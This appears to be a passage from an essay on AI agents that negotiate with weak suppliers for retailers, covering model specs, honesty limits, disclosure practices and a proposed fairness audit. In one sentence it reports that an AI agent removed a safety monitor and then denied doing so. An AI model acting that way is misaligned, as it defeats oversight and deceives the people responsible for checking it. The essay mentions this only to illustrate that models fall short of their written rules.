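The Model Spec may do more for weak suppliers through its guidance on following the retailer's own intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz explains that the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. A manager who would gladly have spared twenty dependent suppliers might only need to be asked before the launch. The model could ask her if it had data suggesting which suppliers were dependent.

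Models don't always behave as these documents describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the revision, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Neither document affects the offers a scripted agent makes.

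### Honest, but working for the retailer

Suppose the printing firm's owner asks the agent whether a rival has offered a lower price, and how small a discount the retailer would accept. An honest agent can't invent a rival offer, but it can decline to say that the retailer would settle for 1%, just as the owner can keep her own lowest price to herself.

If the agent represented the supplier's interests, it would advise her to hold out for 1%. It would then work against the retailer that deployed it, and no retailer would use it for long. It would also represent her badly, because she didn't choose or instruct it, and it doesn't know her costs or plans. An agent that claimed to look after both sides could harm her by leading her to confide things that help the retailer.

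Honesty and consideration therefore don't guarantee her good terms. Only the limits prevent a polite agent that never lies from persuading her to accept the 3% discount and the 60-day wait, which together cost her $8,466 a year.

Honesty would help the owner most if she asked whether refusing would lose her the contract. The agent can't answer truthfully unless the retailer has decided, so somebody at the retailer has to think about it. If the retailer is happy to continue on the old terms, the agent can promise this in its first message so that the owner doesn't have to guess. GEP recommends telling suppliers at the outset what is negotiable, what is fixed and why the buyer is making the proposal. In the MIT CTL article, Revilla and Saenz add that companies should disclose that they are using AI and how they will use the other side's data. For example, a supplier that has just revealed it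 is short of cash would want to know whether the agent will still have that information next year.

### An audit for lost restraint

To find out whether automation has made it harsher towards weak suppliers, a retailer would have to compare the agent's results with those of its human buyers. It would group suppliers by size and by their dependence on it, then calculate the average change in price and payment days for each group. Suppliers that refused would count as zero, since leaving them out would exaggerate what the agent took. The results for price might look like these invented figures:

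| Average discount | Independent suppliers | Dependent suppliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human buyers, before automation | 0.8% | 0.6% | −0.2 points |
| Agent's campaign | 0.9% | 1.9% | +1.0 points |

Here the agent took only slightly more from independent suppliers than the human buyers did, but about three times as much from dependent ones. A general change in the market would probably have affected both groups, so this pattern would suggest that the buyers had been holding back and the agent was not.

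The comparison should include only suppliers that a human buyer bargained with. If nobody contacted a supplier, its past discount of zero may reflect the buyers' lack of time. This restriction would remove many tail-end suppliers from the audit, and the retailer might have too few left to draw a conclusion. It could get better evidence by having human buyers negotiate with a random sample of suppliers in the next campaign.

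The auditor would also track the suppliers that refused. She could check whether the retailer renewed their contracts, and whether over the next year it ordered less from them, paid them later or stopped inviting them to bid. She would compare them with similar suppliers that the retailer had randomly left out of the campaign, to see what would have happened anyway.

Survival is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. The auditor would check two or three years later whether each supplier was still in business. The French hauliers' risk of bankruptcy was about 2.4% before the law changed. The auditor would need roughly 11,000 suppliers that the agent had contacted, and as many that it hadn't, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.4% to 3%. Few retailers could provide that many alone, but a vendor such as Pactum could pool its clients' records.

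Pactum publishes only totals and overall rates for its campaigns, with no breakdown by supplier size or dependence. Walmart's published pilot results are also averages. Pactum's median extension of 30 days could come from firms of every size giving 30 days, or from large suppliers giving 15 and an equal number of small ones giving 45. Pactum could at least publish a breakdown by contract size using only its own records.
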